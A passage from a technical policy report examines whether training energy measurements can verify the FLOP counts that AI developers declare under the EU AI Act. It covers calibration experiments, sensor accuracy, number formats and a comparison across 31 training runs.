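*E* is the measured energy in joules, minus what the GPUs would have used if idle. *D* is the number of terabytes moved to and from the GPUs' memory, *N* the number moved between the GPUs, and *t* the duration in seconds. The constants are *a* and *b*, the joules needed to move a terabyte by each route; *P*, the overhead power in watts; and *c*, the energy in joules per trillion FLOPs.

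The researcher fitted the constants to a random two thirds of the workloads, used them to estimate the FLOPs of the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The median error was 15.1%. It fell to 12.9% when the estimator used only power, without the memory signal or the data sent between GPUs. Dropping only the data sent between GPUs made no difference, so the improvement came from dropping the memory signal. That signal measures how often the memory is active rather than how much data it moves, which may be why it didn't help.

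A small neural network that used all three signals and the duration reduced the median error to 10.4%. This figure may slightly understate the error, because it is the best result from several versions compared on the same 88 workloads.

The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an NVIDIA GPU and a 25-watt power limit. Of 26 configurations, 21 passed the 80% activity filter. The researcher calibrated on 14 of these and tested on the other seven, again with 200 random splits, and the mean absolute error was 4.5%. But in 59% of the splits, at least one of the seven test workloads was off by more than 10%. Two workloads that were consistently off by that much would be enough to produce roughly this percentage.

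### From a typical error to a range

Half of the estimates were off by more than the median error of 12.9%, but a regulator needs a range that includes almost every accurate declaration. The median error therefore isn't directly comparable with a range whose top is three times its bottom. The table converts the errors into ranges that would cover 95% of workloads, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. The first two rows show the spans assumed for the earlier tests.

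| Method | Reported error | Top of range ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-known range | none | 8 |
| Power-known range | none | 3 |
| V100s, all three signals | 15.1% (median) | 2.6 |
| V100s, power only | 12.9% (median) | 2.2 |
| V100s, neural network | 10.4% (median) | 1.9 |
| Jetson | 4.5% (mean) | 1.2 |

Calibration therefore helps less than the headline errors suggest. The V100 neural network's range is about as wide as the European Commission's 30% margin for declared compute, and only the Jetson's is clearly narrower. Workloads designed to mislead the V100 estimator raised its median error to about 25%.

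### Why the errors were so small

Calibration measures FLOPs per joule directly, on the same machine and with similar programs, so there is no need to assume a utilisation. That assumption is the source of the factor of three in the range when power is known.

The experiments also removed several sources of error. The researcher knew which chips were running. Each experiment used a single number format, whereas uncertainty about the format alone doubled the width of the range for Llama 4. The estimator subtracted measured idle power, so the energy a GPU used while waiting wasn't counted as computation.

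The activity filter probably helped too, because it excludes many of the runs in which GPUs use a lot of electricity but do very little arithmetic. It doesn't catch all of them, since a GPU can be active without doing much arithmetic.

Subtracting idle power requires knowing how long the GPUs ran. The estimator measured this, but a regulator with only a total energy figure would also need the accelerator-hours. Every V100 version of the estimator took power as an input, so the results don't show how much better they are than an estimate from running time alone.

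These experiments lacked much of what complicated the earlier cases. The V100 readings covered only the GPU boards, not the host server or cooling. The training text was random, so the GPUs never waited for slow file storage as they did on Alps. There were also no weeks of hardware failures and no network linking thousands of GPUs.

Scale may matter most. If SMC's MLPerf fine-tuning runs all used the same number of FLOPs, a regulator who calibrated on the single-server run would have overestimated the FLOPs of the 64-server run almost fourfold.

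### Power is easier to predict than FLOPs

In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) recorded utilisation and power in nearly 3,000 single-GPU training runs. They used six types of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD, three families of language models, and batches of one to 128 texts per training step. They aimed to predict power from utilisation, the reverse of what a regulator needs.

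A straight line fitted to each type of GPU predicted power with an average error of 3.5% to 13.7%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size reduced the error to about 1%, close to the random variation between repeated runs.

These small errors don't mean that power is a good guide to FLOPs. Power changes much less than utilisation does, which makes it easy to predict but not very informative:

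| GPU | Utilisation, 1 text → 128 texts | GPU power, 1 text → 128 texts | Increase in FLOPs per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 0.4% → 28.1% | 189 → 307 W | about 43 times |
| NVIDIA L4 | 0.5% → 22.3% | 63 → 70 W | about 40 times |
| AMD MI210 | 1.2% → 44.3% | 72 → 148 W | about 18 times |

When the GPUs process one text at a time, they spend most of their time moving data instead of doing arithmetic. No serious developer would pretrain a large model this way, but generating text during reinforcement learning has a similar effect, as the Olmo 3 runs showed. The NVIDIA GPUs were active only 40% to 55% of the time with one text, so the V100 experiment's filter would have excluded such runs. The filter would not have worked on the MI210, which reports 100% activity whatever the batch size.

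Using the fitted line to estimate an A100's utilisation from its power draw magnifies the error. Power rises by about 4.5 watts for each percentage point of utilisation, and the line's average error is 11%, or 34 watts at a draw of 307 watts. That error corresponds to 7.5 percentage points of utilisation, so a GPU running at 28% could appear to be running at anywhere from about 21% to 36%. The 11% error in power therefore becomes a 27% error in FLOPs.

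If the regulator also knew the number format and batch size, and the error in power fell to 1%, the error in FLOPs would be only 2% or 3%. The L4's power, by contrast, barely changes. This made it the easiest to predict, to within 3.5%, but it also makes a power reading almost useless for estimating the L4's FLOPs.

### The Brookhaven servers

Whole servers have the same problem. Newkirk and colleagues used their H100 readings, which averaged at most 76% of the servers' rated power, to fit a curve that predicts a server's average power from *x*, the number of FLOPs it performs in each training step:

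**power in kW = 1.86 + *β* × log(*x*) ÷ (5.11 + log(*x*))**

The server draws 1.86 kW when idle. The constant *β* is 6.89 for language models and 6.28 for the image-recognition models tested. Power rises more and more slowly as *x* grows.

The curve's energy estimates were off by about 11% on average for the workloads used to fit it, and by 5.4% for four others. Estimates based on rated power had larger average errors, 27% using the GPUs' rating and 37% using the server's. Four workloads are a small test, though, and one of them closely resembled runs used to fit the curve.

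In the paper's example, 20,000 H100s train a model for 90 days. The curve gives 49 GWh, while the server's rated power gives 68 GWh. A regulator who had the correct 49 GWh but divided it by the rated power would estimate 28% too few GPU-hours.

The curve is useful for finding system power, but it can't be reversed to find FLOPs:

| Task | Servers | FLOPs per server per step | Average power per server |
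|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 64 | 9.4 × 10^16 | 7.67 kW |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 7.73 kW |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 64 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 5.91 kW |

The GPT-3 servers performed 41 times as many FLOPs per step as those in the eight-server Llama run, yet drew almost the same power. The two Llama runs had the same FLOPs per step, but their power differed by about 30%. Even with a perfect estimate of *x*, a regulator would still need the number of training steps to calculate the total.

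One of the inputs also looks wrong. Newkirk and colleagues list 6.0 × 10^18 FLOPs per step for a model with 13 billion parameters that processed eight texts at a time. At 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, each text would need nearly 10 million tokens, so the figure is probably about a thousand times too high. Correcting it would lower the curve's predicted power for that run by only about 3%, because power depends little on *x* once a server is busy.

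### The same multiplication can use different amounts of energy

Even with the chip, program and number of operations fixed, energy use depends on the numbers the chip is multiplying. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs* (2024), Gregersen, Patel and Choukse repeatedly multiplied matrices of the same size on an A100 and changed only their contents. Power varied by almost 40%. Each multiplication took the same time, so the energy per FLOP varied just as much.

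Power was lower when the matrices contained similar values, sorted values or many zeros. The researchers suspect that such data makes fewer bits in the chip flip between 0 and 1. They found similar trends on the V100 and H100.

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) found a larger effect on an A100 using 64-bit numbers. The GPU drew 67% more power when multiplying random values than fixed ones, and the multiplication ran about 4% slower. Together these raise energy per FLOP by about 74%.

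On newer chips, the numbers being multiplied can affect speed as well. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) timed otherwise identical multiplications on NVIDIA's B300 in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*. In the type of multiplication used for mixture-of-experts models, replacing ordinary random weights with zeros cut the time by 39%, and replacing them with random signs of a fixed magnitude cut it by 16%. The team discovered this by accident because one of two systems it was comparing had uninitialised weights.

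They didn't record power in that test, so the cause is uncertain. Data that needs more power may push the chip to its power limit and force it to slow down. In a separate stress test, B300s at their power limit lowered their clock speed from 1,174 to 960 MHz, and throughput fell by 15%. If that is the cause, an energy check has the same problem as on the A100, because running longer at the same power also uses more energy per FLOP.

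Real training runs probably differ from one another much less than these experiments suggest, because nobody trains a model whose weights are all zero or sorted. Gregersen and colleagues also found that changing the spread of ordinary random values had no significant effect on power.

The concern applies more to calibration, because test workloads often use artificial data. The V100 experiment used random tokens, while Enskat and Wiesner filled each batch with copies of one English prompt. If real text makes the chips draw more power than the test data did, an estimator calibrated on the test data will overestimate the FLOPs of a real run. A regulator could reduce this risk by calibrating on part of the developer's training run.

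### How accurate are the built-in sensors?

Most of these experiments relied on the power sensors built into the GPUs. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, examined the sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and checked some against an external meter. NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts, but the error was closer to ±5%, or ±35 watts on an H100 at full power.

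For each card, the error was almost perfectly proportional to the power. Calibrating on the same card therefore removes most of it, which is another advantage the V100 experiment had. If a regulator calibrates on one set of GPUs and checks another, calibration won't remove this error, although much of it should average out over thousands of cards. Even an uncorrected 5% error is small compared with a range that spans a factor of three.

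Timing can cause larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor updates every 100 milliseconds but can base each reading on only the last 25 milliseconds, which leaves 75% of the running time unmeasured. Ai2 took readings from OLMo's A100s every 25 milliseconds, so if it used these sensors, it would have recorded each value about four times. The V100's sensor covers half the running time, but the 2026 experiment read it only twice a second, so the readings covered 2% of each run.

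These gaps can cause large errors for short programs. Yang and colleagues ran nine benchmarks once each and found that the energy calculated from the sensor was off by 39% on average. Repeating the programs, adding short delays and discarding the first readings reduced the error to about 5%. A training run that lasts for weeks repeats similar steps many thousands of times, so the gaps should matter little unless the power rises and falls in sync with the sensor's readings.

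How closely a GPU's energy readings track an external meter also depends on the software that reads the sensor. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, trained 500 image-recognition models on an H100 and compared the sensor readings with those of a calibrated external meter. With NVIDIA's command-line tool, the correlation was only 0.64 for single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds. The tool had returned too few readings in 39% of these passes. Over complete training runs, the correlation rose to 0.99. Reading the sensor through NVIDIA's programming library gave 0.99 even for single passes.

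The sensors can miss some of the energy even when the correlation is high. The server in that study had four H100s, along with sensors for its processors and memory. When it was idle, the external meter showed 783 watts more than all the built-in sensors combined, and the gap grew to 941 watts under a processor and memory stress test. The sensors therefore missed roughly 200 to 235 watts per GPU.

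On the GH200, the module used for Apertus, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" GPU power reading also includes the CPU, while the "average" reading covers only the GPU. An outsider who confused the two would use the wrong system power, even if both readings were accurate.

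## The cases compared: containment, width and independence

Six developers have released enough information about 31 language-model training runs to convert energy into FLOPs and compare the result with a separate FLOP figure. The disclosed FLOPs lie inside the power-known range for 26 of the runs. But developers recorded energy independently of both accelerator-hours and FLOPs for only eight runs, all from Ai2.

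### The 31 runs

FLOPs and ranges in the table are in units of 10^23, so the European threshold of 10^25 is 100 in these units. "Readings × hours" means the developer measured average power and someone multiplied it by the running time. "Sampled node" means the developer read the power of one server throughout the run and scaled it up.

| Run | Chip | Energy (MWh) | Basis of energy | FLOPs | Power-known range | Chip-known range | Inside | Implied utilisation |
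|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (2019) | TPU v3 | 85.7 | Readings × hours | 0.405 | 0.22–0.66 | 0.094–0.75 | Both | 37% |
| Meena (2019) | TPU v3 | 232 | Readings × hours | 1.12 | 0.65–2.0 | 0.26–2.1 | Both | 34% |
| GShard-600B (2020) | TPU v3 | 24.1 | Readings × hours | 0.133 | 0.068–0.20 | 0.027–0.22 | Both | 39% |
| Switch Transformer (2020) | TPU v3 | 179 | Readings × hours | 0.822 | 0.59–1.8 | 0.20–1.6 | Both | 28% |
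| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | 1,287 | Imputed from FLOPs | 3.14 | 3.2–9.6 | 2.2–18 | Chip-known only | 19.7% |
| GLaM (2021) | TPU v4 | 456 | Readings × hours | 3.5 | 2.5–7.5 | – | Power-known | 28% |
| LaMDA (2022) | TPU v3 | 451 | Imputed | 3.55 | 1.3–3.8 | 0.50–4.0 | Both | 56.5% |
| PaLM (2022) | TPU v4 | 3,180 | Readings × hours | 25 | 17–50 | – | Power-known | 30% |
| BLOOM (2022) | A100 | 564 | Readings × hours | 3.87 | 2.4–7.3 | 2.0–16 | Both | 32% |
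| OPT-175B (2022) | A100 | 356 | Imputed | 3.15 | 1.8–5.5 | 1.1–9.1 | Both | 35% |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | A100 | 36 | Imputed | 0.40 | 0.19–0.56 | 0.12–0.93 | Both | 43% |
| LLaMA 13B (2023) | A100 | 59 | Imputed | 0.78 | 0.30–0.91 | 0.19–1.5 | Both | 51% |
| LLaMA 33B (2023) | A100 | 233 | Imputed | 2.7 | 1.2–3.6 | 0.74–6.0 | Both | 46% |
| LLaMA 65B (2023) | A100 | 449 | Imputed | 5.5 | 2.3–6.9 | 1.4–11 | Both | 48% |
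| Llama 2 34B (2023) | A100 | 363 | Imputed | 3.7 | 2.3–7.0 | 1.3–10 | Both | 31% |
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | A100 | 688 | Imputed | 7.6 | 3.9–12 | 2.4–19 | Both | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | H100 | 1,022 | Imputed | 7.2 | 10–31 | 6.5–52 | Chip-known only | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | H100 | 4,900 | Imputed | 63 | 50–150 | 31–250 | Both | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | H100 | 21,588 | Imputed | 380 | 220–660 | 140–1,100 | Both | 35% |
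| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | H100 | 3,500 | Imputed | 41 | 36–110 | 22–180 | Both | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | H100 | 1,666 | Imputed | 22 | 17–51 | 11–85 | Both | 26% |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | MI250X | 135 | Sampled node | 1.02 | 0.93–2.8 | 0.47–3.7 | Both | 22% |
| OLMo 7B twin (2024) | A100 | 104 | Sampled node | 0.83 | 0.69–2.1 | 0.37–2.9 | Both | 24% |
| OLMo 1B (2024) | H100 | 25 | Sampled node | 0.22 | 0.29–0.88 | 0.16–1.3 | Chip-known only | 15% |
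| OLMoE (2024) | H100 | 45 | Sampled node | 0.30 | 0.53–1.6 | 0.29–2.3 | Chip-known only | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B (2024) | H100 | 131 | Sampled node | 1.8 | 1.5–4.6 | 0.83–6.7 | Both | 23% |
| OLMo 2 13B (2024) | H100 | 257 | Sampled node | 4.6 | 3.0–9.0 | 1.6–13 | Both | 31% |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | H100 | 146 | Sampled node | 2.5 | 1.7–5.1 | 0.93–7.4 | Both | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | H100 | 681 | Sampled node | 10.6 | 8.0–24 | 4.3–35 | Both | 26% |
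| Apertus 70B (2025) | GH200 | 3,360 | Imputed | 67.4 | 43–130 | 15–120 | Both | 32% |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | GH200 | 1,150 | Imputed | 13.6 | 15–44 | 5.1–41 | Chip-known only | 19% |

The energy figures don't all cover the same equipment. Most of Google's include cooling, as do Meta's for OPT and the first LLaMA models, while Ai2's cover only the GPUs. For Llama 2 and later models, the energy in the table is GPU-hours multiplied by the stated power. The two TPU v4 runs have no chip-known range because there is no TDP to calculate it from.

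The comparison leaves out the MLPerf runs, because nobody published their FLOPs, and the experiments on single GPUs and small workstations, because they measured errors and did not test these ranges. Ai2's experimental model with 20 million parameters, which ran at about 5% utilisation, would have been another case that fell outside its estimated range.

### Containment, counted three ways

| Runs included | Number | Inside power-known range | Inside chip-known range |
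|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31 | 26 | 29 of 29 |
| Power measured during the run | 16 | 13 | 14 of 14 |
| Energy recorded independently of accelerator-hours and FLOPs | 8 | 6 | 8 of 8 |

In all five misses, the disclosed FLOPs are below the range. A regulator looking for under-reporting would therefore have wrongly suspected about one run in six. GPT-3 and Apertus 1.5 missed by less than 10%, and the other three are small models.

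Lowering the minimum utilisation from 20% to 10% would have let all five pass, but it would have doubled the width of the range. The median run in the table had a utilisation of 30%. Its developer could have declared a third less compute than it used and still passed with the 20% minimum, or two thirds less with the 10% minimum.

Four of the 26 passes are also uncertain. OPT passes on Meta's assumed 34 days of training but fails on the 63 days in the logbook. Scout and Maverick fail if Meta trained them in an 8-bit format, and OLMo 7B fails if its energy figure covers only the first 2 trillion tokens. If all four failed, 22 of 31 would still pass.

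The chip-known range never failed, but it is so wide that almost any honest figure would pass, along with many dishonest ones.

The second row of the table counts GPT-3, because OpenAI supplied a power figure, but not LaMDA, because Google took LaMDA's power figure from Meena. Of these runs, the third row leaves out the eight that are not Ai2's, because their energy figures are average power multiplied by a running time or, for GPT-3, by a time calculated from the FLOPs.

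Ai2's eight runs are the closest to a real test, even though each relies on one sampled server. No full training run in the table had a meter on every server from start to finish. SMC's benchmark runs come nearest to that standard, but they lasted only minutes.

The independent cases are also small. The largest, Olmo 3 32B, used about a tenth of the European compute threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is the only run in the table above the threshold, and its energy figure is GPU-hours multiplied by a power rating.

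### What makes the range wide

| Source of uncertainty | Possible factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 3 | The assumed 20% to 60% |
| System power | 2.7 | The assumed 0.6 to 1.6 times TDP |
| Energy boundary | up to 2.1 | GPUs alone or the whole building, using Ai2's overheads for Olmo 3 |
| Downtime and slow running | 1.1 to 1.9 | BLOOM and OPT, actual time against time at the training speed |
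| Work outside the final run | 1.5 to 5.6 | Ai2's models up to OLMo 2 13B, and Olmo 3 |

Neither range allows for the last three factors, which are mistakes waiting to happen when a regulator misunderstands what an energy figure covers.

Downtime shouldn't be multiplied by the other factors, because utilisation averaged over the whole run already includes it. It is a separate source of error only when a regulator uses the speed a developer reports for normal training.

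Errors in utilisation or power can raise or lower the estimate, but energy used for work outside the final run always raises it, as does cooling energy that a regulator forgets to subtract. The overestimate would be largest for developers that run many experiments before the final model.

### Olmo 3 32B, one fact at a time

Suppose a regulator knows only that Ai2 used H100s and that the Texas cluster consumed 10.3 GWh for the whole Olmo 3 project. The final run could have used anywhere from a tenth of that to all of it. The tenth is a guess, but in the projects above the share was between 14% and 67%. The regulator also doesn't know whether the figure covers the GPUs alone or the whole building, how much power the GPUs drew, or whether Ai2 trained in a 16-bit or an 8-bit format.

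| Fact learned | Estimated FLOPs | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chip and the project's energy | 3.1 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^26 | about 330 |
| This run used 1,423 MWh | 4.3 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^25 | 33 |
| That covers the whole building, and the GPUs used 681 MWh | 4.3 × 10^23 to 6.9 × 10^24 | 16 |
| The format was 16-bit | 4.3 × 10^23 to 3.5 × 10^24 | 8 |
| Each GPU drew about 607 watts | 8.0 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^24 | 3 |

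Every range contains the disclosed 1.06 × 10^24 FLOPs. Because the factors multiply, each fact narrows the range by the same proportion regardless of the order in which the regulator learns them. Separating the run from the rest of the project narrows the range most, by a factor of ten. With the narrower span of shares seen in actual projects, that factor would be about five, still larger than for any other fact.

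How much of this information a regulator needs depends on the question. Once the run's energy use and what that figure covers are known, the whole range of compute estimates is below the European threshold, even though the highest estimate is still 16 times the lowest.

The remaining factor is utilisation. Ai2 reported 41% during normal training, which would give 1.6 × 10^24 FLOPs, 54% too many. Subtracting the 26% of GPU time that the run lost lowers the estimate to 1.2 × 10^24, which is still 14% too high. But calculating the lost time required the number of training tokens, and anyone who has that number can calculate the FLOPs without using the energy figure.

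### An unknown number format can double or quadruple the estimate

By a rule of thumb from Erben and colleagues, each halving of the number of bits doubles peak throughput, so a 4-bit format has about four times the peak of a 16-bit one on chips that support it. If the regulator keeps the same assumptions about utilisation, not knowing the format widens the ranges as follows:

| Possible formats | Power-known range, top ÷ bottom | Chip-known range, top ÷ bottom |
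|---|---|---|
| One, known | 3 | 8 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit | 6 | 16 |
| 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit | 12 | 32 |

NVIDIA already trains large models in 4-bit formats. Its *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 12.7 billion active parameters, pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, mostly in the company's own 4-bit format, NVFP4. That comes to about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, a fifth of the European threshold. In June, NVIDIA (2026) released the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters and was also trained with a 4-bit recipe. A model of that size would reach the threshold at about 30 trillion tokens, only a fifth more than the smaller model's total.

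"4-bit" describes most of the arithmetic in Nemotron 3 Super but not all of it. NVIDIA kept the last 15% of the network in a 16-bit format for stability, along with the attention projections, the embeddings and a few other parts. One type of layer used 8 bits. If 15% of the operations ran at 16-bit speed and everything else at 4-bit speed, the chips could reach at most

1 ÷ (0.15 × 4 + 0.85) ≈ 69%

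of their 4-bit peak, even with no other losses. A utilisation of 60% would then mean running at 87% of what this mix of formats allows, which no run in the table came close to. The top of the 20% to 60% span is too high for this kind of training.

The bottom is probably too high as well. Take a 16-bit run at 40% utilisation, and suppose that it spends 40% of its time on arithmetic at full speed and 60% moving data or waiting. Doubling the speed of arithmetic shortens the first part to 20 and leaves the second at 60, so utilisation falls to 20 ÷ 80 = 25%. Quadrupling it gives 10 ÷ 70, or 14%. Doing the same for both ends of the usual span gives:

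| Format | Utilisation if everything speeds up | Utilisation if only arithmetic speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 20–60% | 20–60% |
| 8-bit | 20–60% | 11–43% |
| 4-bit | 20–60% | 6–27% |

The right-hand column is pessimistic because smaller numbers also take less time to move, but for 8-bit training it is close to the few known figures. Meta's Behemoth reached 19.7% of the 8-bit peak, not counting lost time, and NVIDIA reached 46% in a short benchmark run. Scout would have reached 11% if Meta trained it in 8 bits. A minimum of about 10% seems sensible for 8-bit runs. There is no published utilisation figure for 4-bit runs, and their minimum could be lower.

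Utilisation falls when a developer switches to fewer bits, so the run gains less speed than the ratings suggest. This narrows the range of estimates when the number format is unknown. If only arithmetic speeds up, a run in an unknown format operates at between 20% and 109% of the 16-bit peak, so the top of the power-known range is 5.5 times the bottom. If everything speeds up, the top is 12 times the bottom. The true ratio is probably in between.

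When a training run uses several number formats on the same chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the lowest-precision format, accepting that this may overestimate compute. This is a reasonable precaution for deciding which models deserve attention, but a bad rule for checking a declaration, because it raises the whole estimated range and makes honestly declared figures look too low. For Nemotron 3 Super, the rule would assign the 16-bit layers a peak speed four times their real one.

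A dishonest developer would prefer to make the opposite error and claim that a 4-bit run used 16 bits. This could lower the estimated range by a factor of four without changing the electricity figure or the number of chips. The number format appears in the training code and configuration files, so a regulator would need to see those or trust the developer.

Formats outside the usual sequence can cause larger errors. Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *Made in Hungary*, tried to reconstruct the training of a Hungarian model whose developers reported "float32" on four A100s. That label could mean true 32-bit arithmetic, in which an A100 reaches 19.5 trillion FLOP/s, or TF32, a faster mode for 32-bit numbers, in which it reaches 156 trillion, eight times as many. At the slower speed, training would have taken more than 17,000 hours, or about two years, which did not fit the project's timeline,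 so they assumed TF32.

With extremely small number formats, it becomes unclear what counts as an operation. Experimental BitNet models use 1-bit weights and replace most multiplications with additions. For these models, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in 6 × parameters × tokens could fall to 0.16, based on a BitNet step using 0.20 picojoules and a 16-bit step using 7.66. Checking FLOPs counted this way against energy would be circular, because the count is itself derived from energy figures.

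### Few developers publish enough to run the test

Thirty-one runs is a small part of what developers have trained. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* searched Epoch AI's database of 897 notable models for the necessary data. The database had the training time for 199 models and the number of chips for 168, but both for only 131, or 15%. For another 103, the study divided the training FLOPs by the chip's peak throughput and an assumed utilisation of 27%. The two methods together covered 26% of the database.

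The 27% comes from comparing the two methods on models with enough data for both. It is close to the median of 30% in the table above, so it is a fair guess for a typical run. But GPU-hours calculated from FLOPs can't be used to check FLOPs, so at most the 131 models can be used for that check. The study estimated the energy of those models' chips from TDP, so it adds no power readings.

The energy-based estimate for GPT-4 (2023) only restates the GPU-hours from which the energy was calculated. The study starts from 57 million A100-hours, based on the database, and calculates 27.4 GWh for the servers and 32.8 GWh including the building. Converting the server energy back at the same power returns the same 57 million hours, which give 1.3 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. This range is entirely above the European threshold, so it can be mistaken for independent evidence that GPT-4 exceeded it.

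Osváth and colleagues still used this method in September 2026, multiplying GPU-hours by 400 watts and a PUE of 1.1. They found no official PUE for the Hungarian supercomputer Komondor, so they used Meta's value from the first LLaMA paper. They had first considered the European average of 1.6, which would have raised every energy figure by 45%.

For Racka-4B, Osváth's team produced an emissions estimate within 3.5% of the developers' own. The developers didn't explain their method, so the agreement may only mean that both teams made similar assumptions about the same 64 GPUs and 287 hours. For two other models, Osváth's team reconstructed the GPU-hours from training statistics before converting them to energy. For a fourth, OTP-13B, the team had 276,480 accelerator-hours but made no energy estimate, because SambaNova hasn't published its chip's power consumption.

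Even when a developer publishes both energy and FLOP figures, they may not provide an independent test of an energy-based estimate. For a Nemotron Nano 2 model, NVIDIA (2025) lists 1.45 × 10^24 FLOPs and 708.3 MWh for pretraining, and 1.53 × 10^24 FLOPs and 747.6 MWh in total. Both pairs work out to 569 billion FLOPs per joule, equal to within rounding, so the energy and FLOP figures may not have been measured separately.

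Real measurements would be unlikely to agree this closely, because the total includes later training stages that use hardware differently. NVIDIA labels the energy an estimate, and almost certainly calculated it from the FLOPs or calculated both from the same GPU-hours. If the chips were H100s drawing their rated 700 watts, the constant would correspond to about 40% of their 16-bit peak. The energy figure would then add only an assumption about efficiency to the FLOP figure.

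The model card for the newer Nemotron 3 Super describes the training data dataset by dataset, but gives no total for energy, GPU-hours or FLOP (NVIDIA, 2026).

### European law allows energy estimates that can't check anything

In Annex XI of the EU AI Act, point 2(d) covers computational resources and training time, and point 2(e) covers energy. If a provider doesn't know the energy, it may base the figure on "information about computational resources used".

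A provider can therefore calculate its answer to 2(e) by dividing the FLOPs in 2(d) by an assumed number of FLOPs per joule. As with energy estimated from GPU-hours, converting that energy figure back to FLOPs tests only the assumption, and a false FLOP figure would pass the test.

The estimate gives the authorities an approximate idea of a model's environmental impact when nobody kept power records, and a reasonable assumption about efficiency is enough for that purpose. But the annex doesn't require a provider to explain how it arrived at the energy figure, or even say whether the figure is known or estimated. It also doesn't require the number of chips, which a regulator would need to turn training time into accelerator-hours.

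Outsiders may never see these documents. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request, but only encourages them to consider publishing it. Most models under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Developers of open models such as OLMo and Apertus, which supply much of the public evidence here, may therefore have no duty to document energy use, and developers of closed models can keep their documentation confidential.

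The July text of the regulation amending the Act (Council of the EU, 2026) leaves the wording of Annex XI unchanged, though it changes Annexes I and VIII and adds Annex XIV. It also gives the AI Office detailed powers to enter premises and copy records, but for investigating AI systems, not specifically for checking training compute.

The Commission could improve the energy figures without another law. Article 53(5) allows it to set methods for measuring and calculating the items in points 2(d) and 2(e), and the July text keeps this power. *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act* (Kroet, 2024) reported that in November 2024 officials were already planning secondary legislation on AI's environmental impact. A public consultation followed in April and May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption*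 (2026).

*Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that the standards bodies haven't delivered the energy standards the Commission asked for, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. But the Commission seems to want the relevant data, since Digital Watch reports that it considers data on computational resources, electricity consumption and hardware necessary for a full picture of AI's energy use. If providers had to take the electricity figure from power logs for the declared run, a regulator could compare it with the run's FLOPs.
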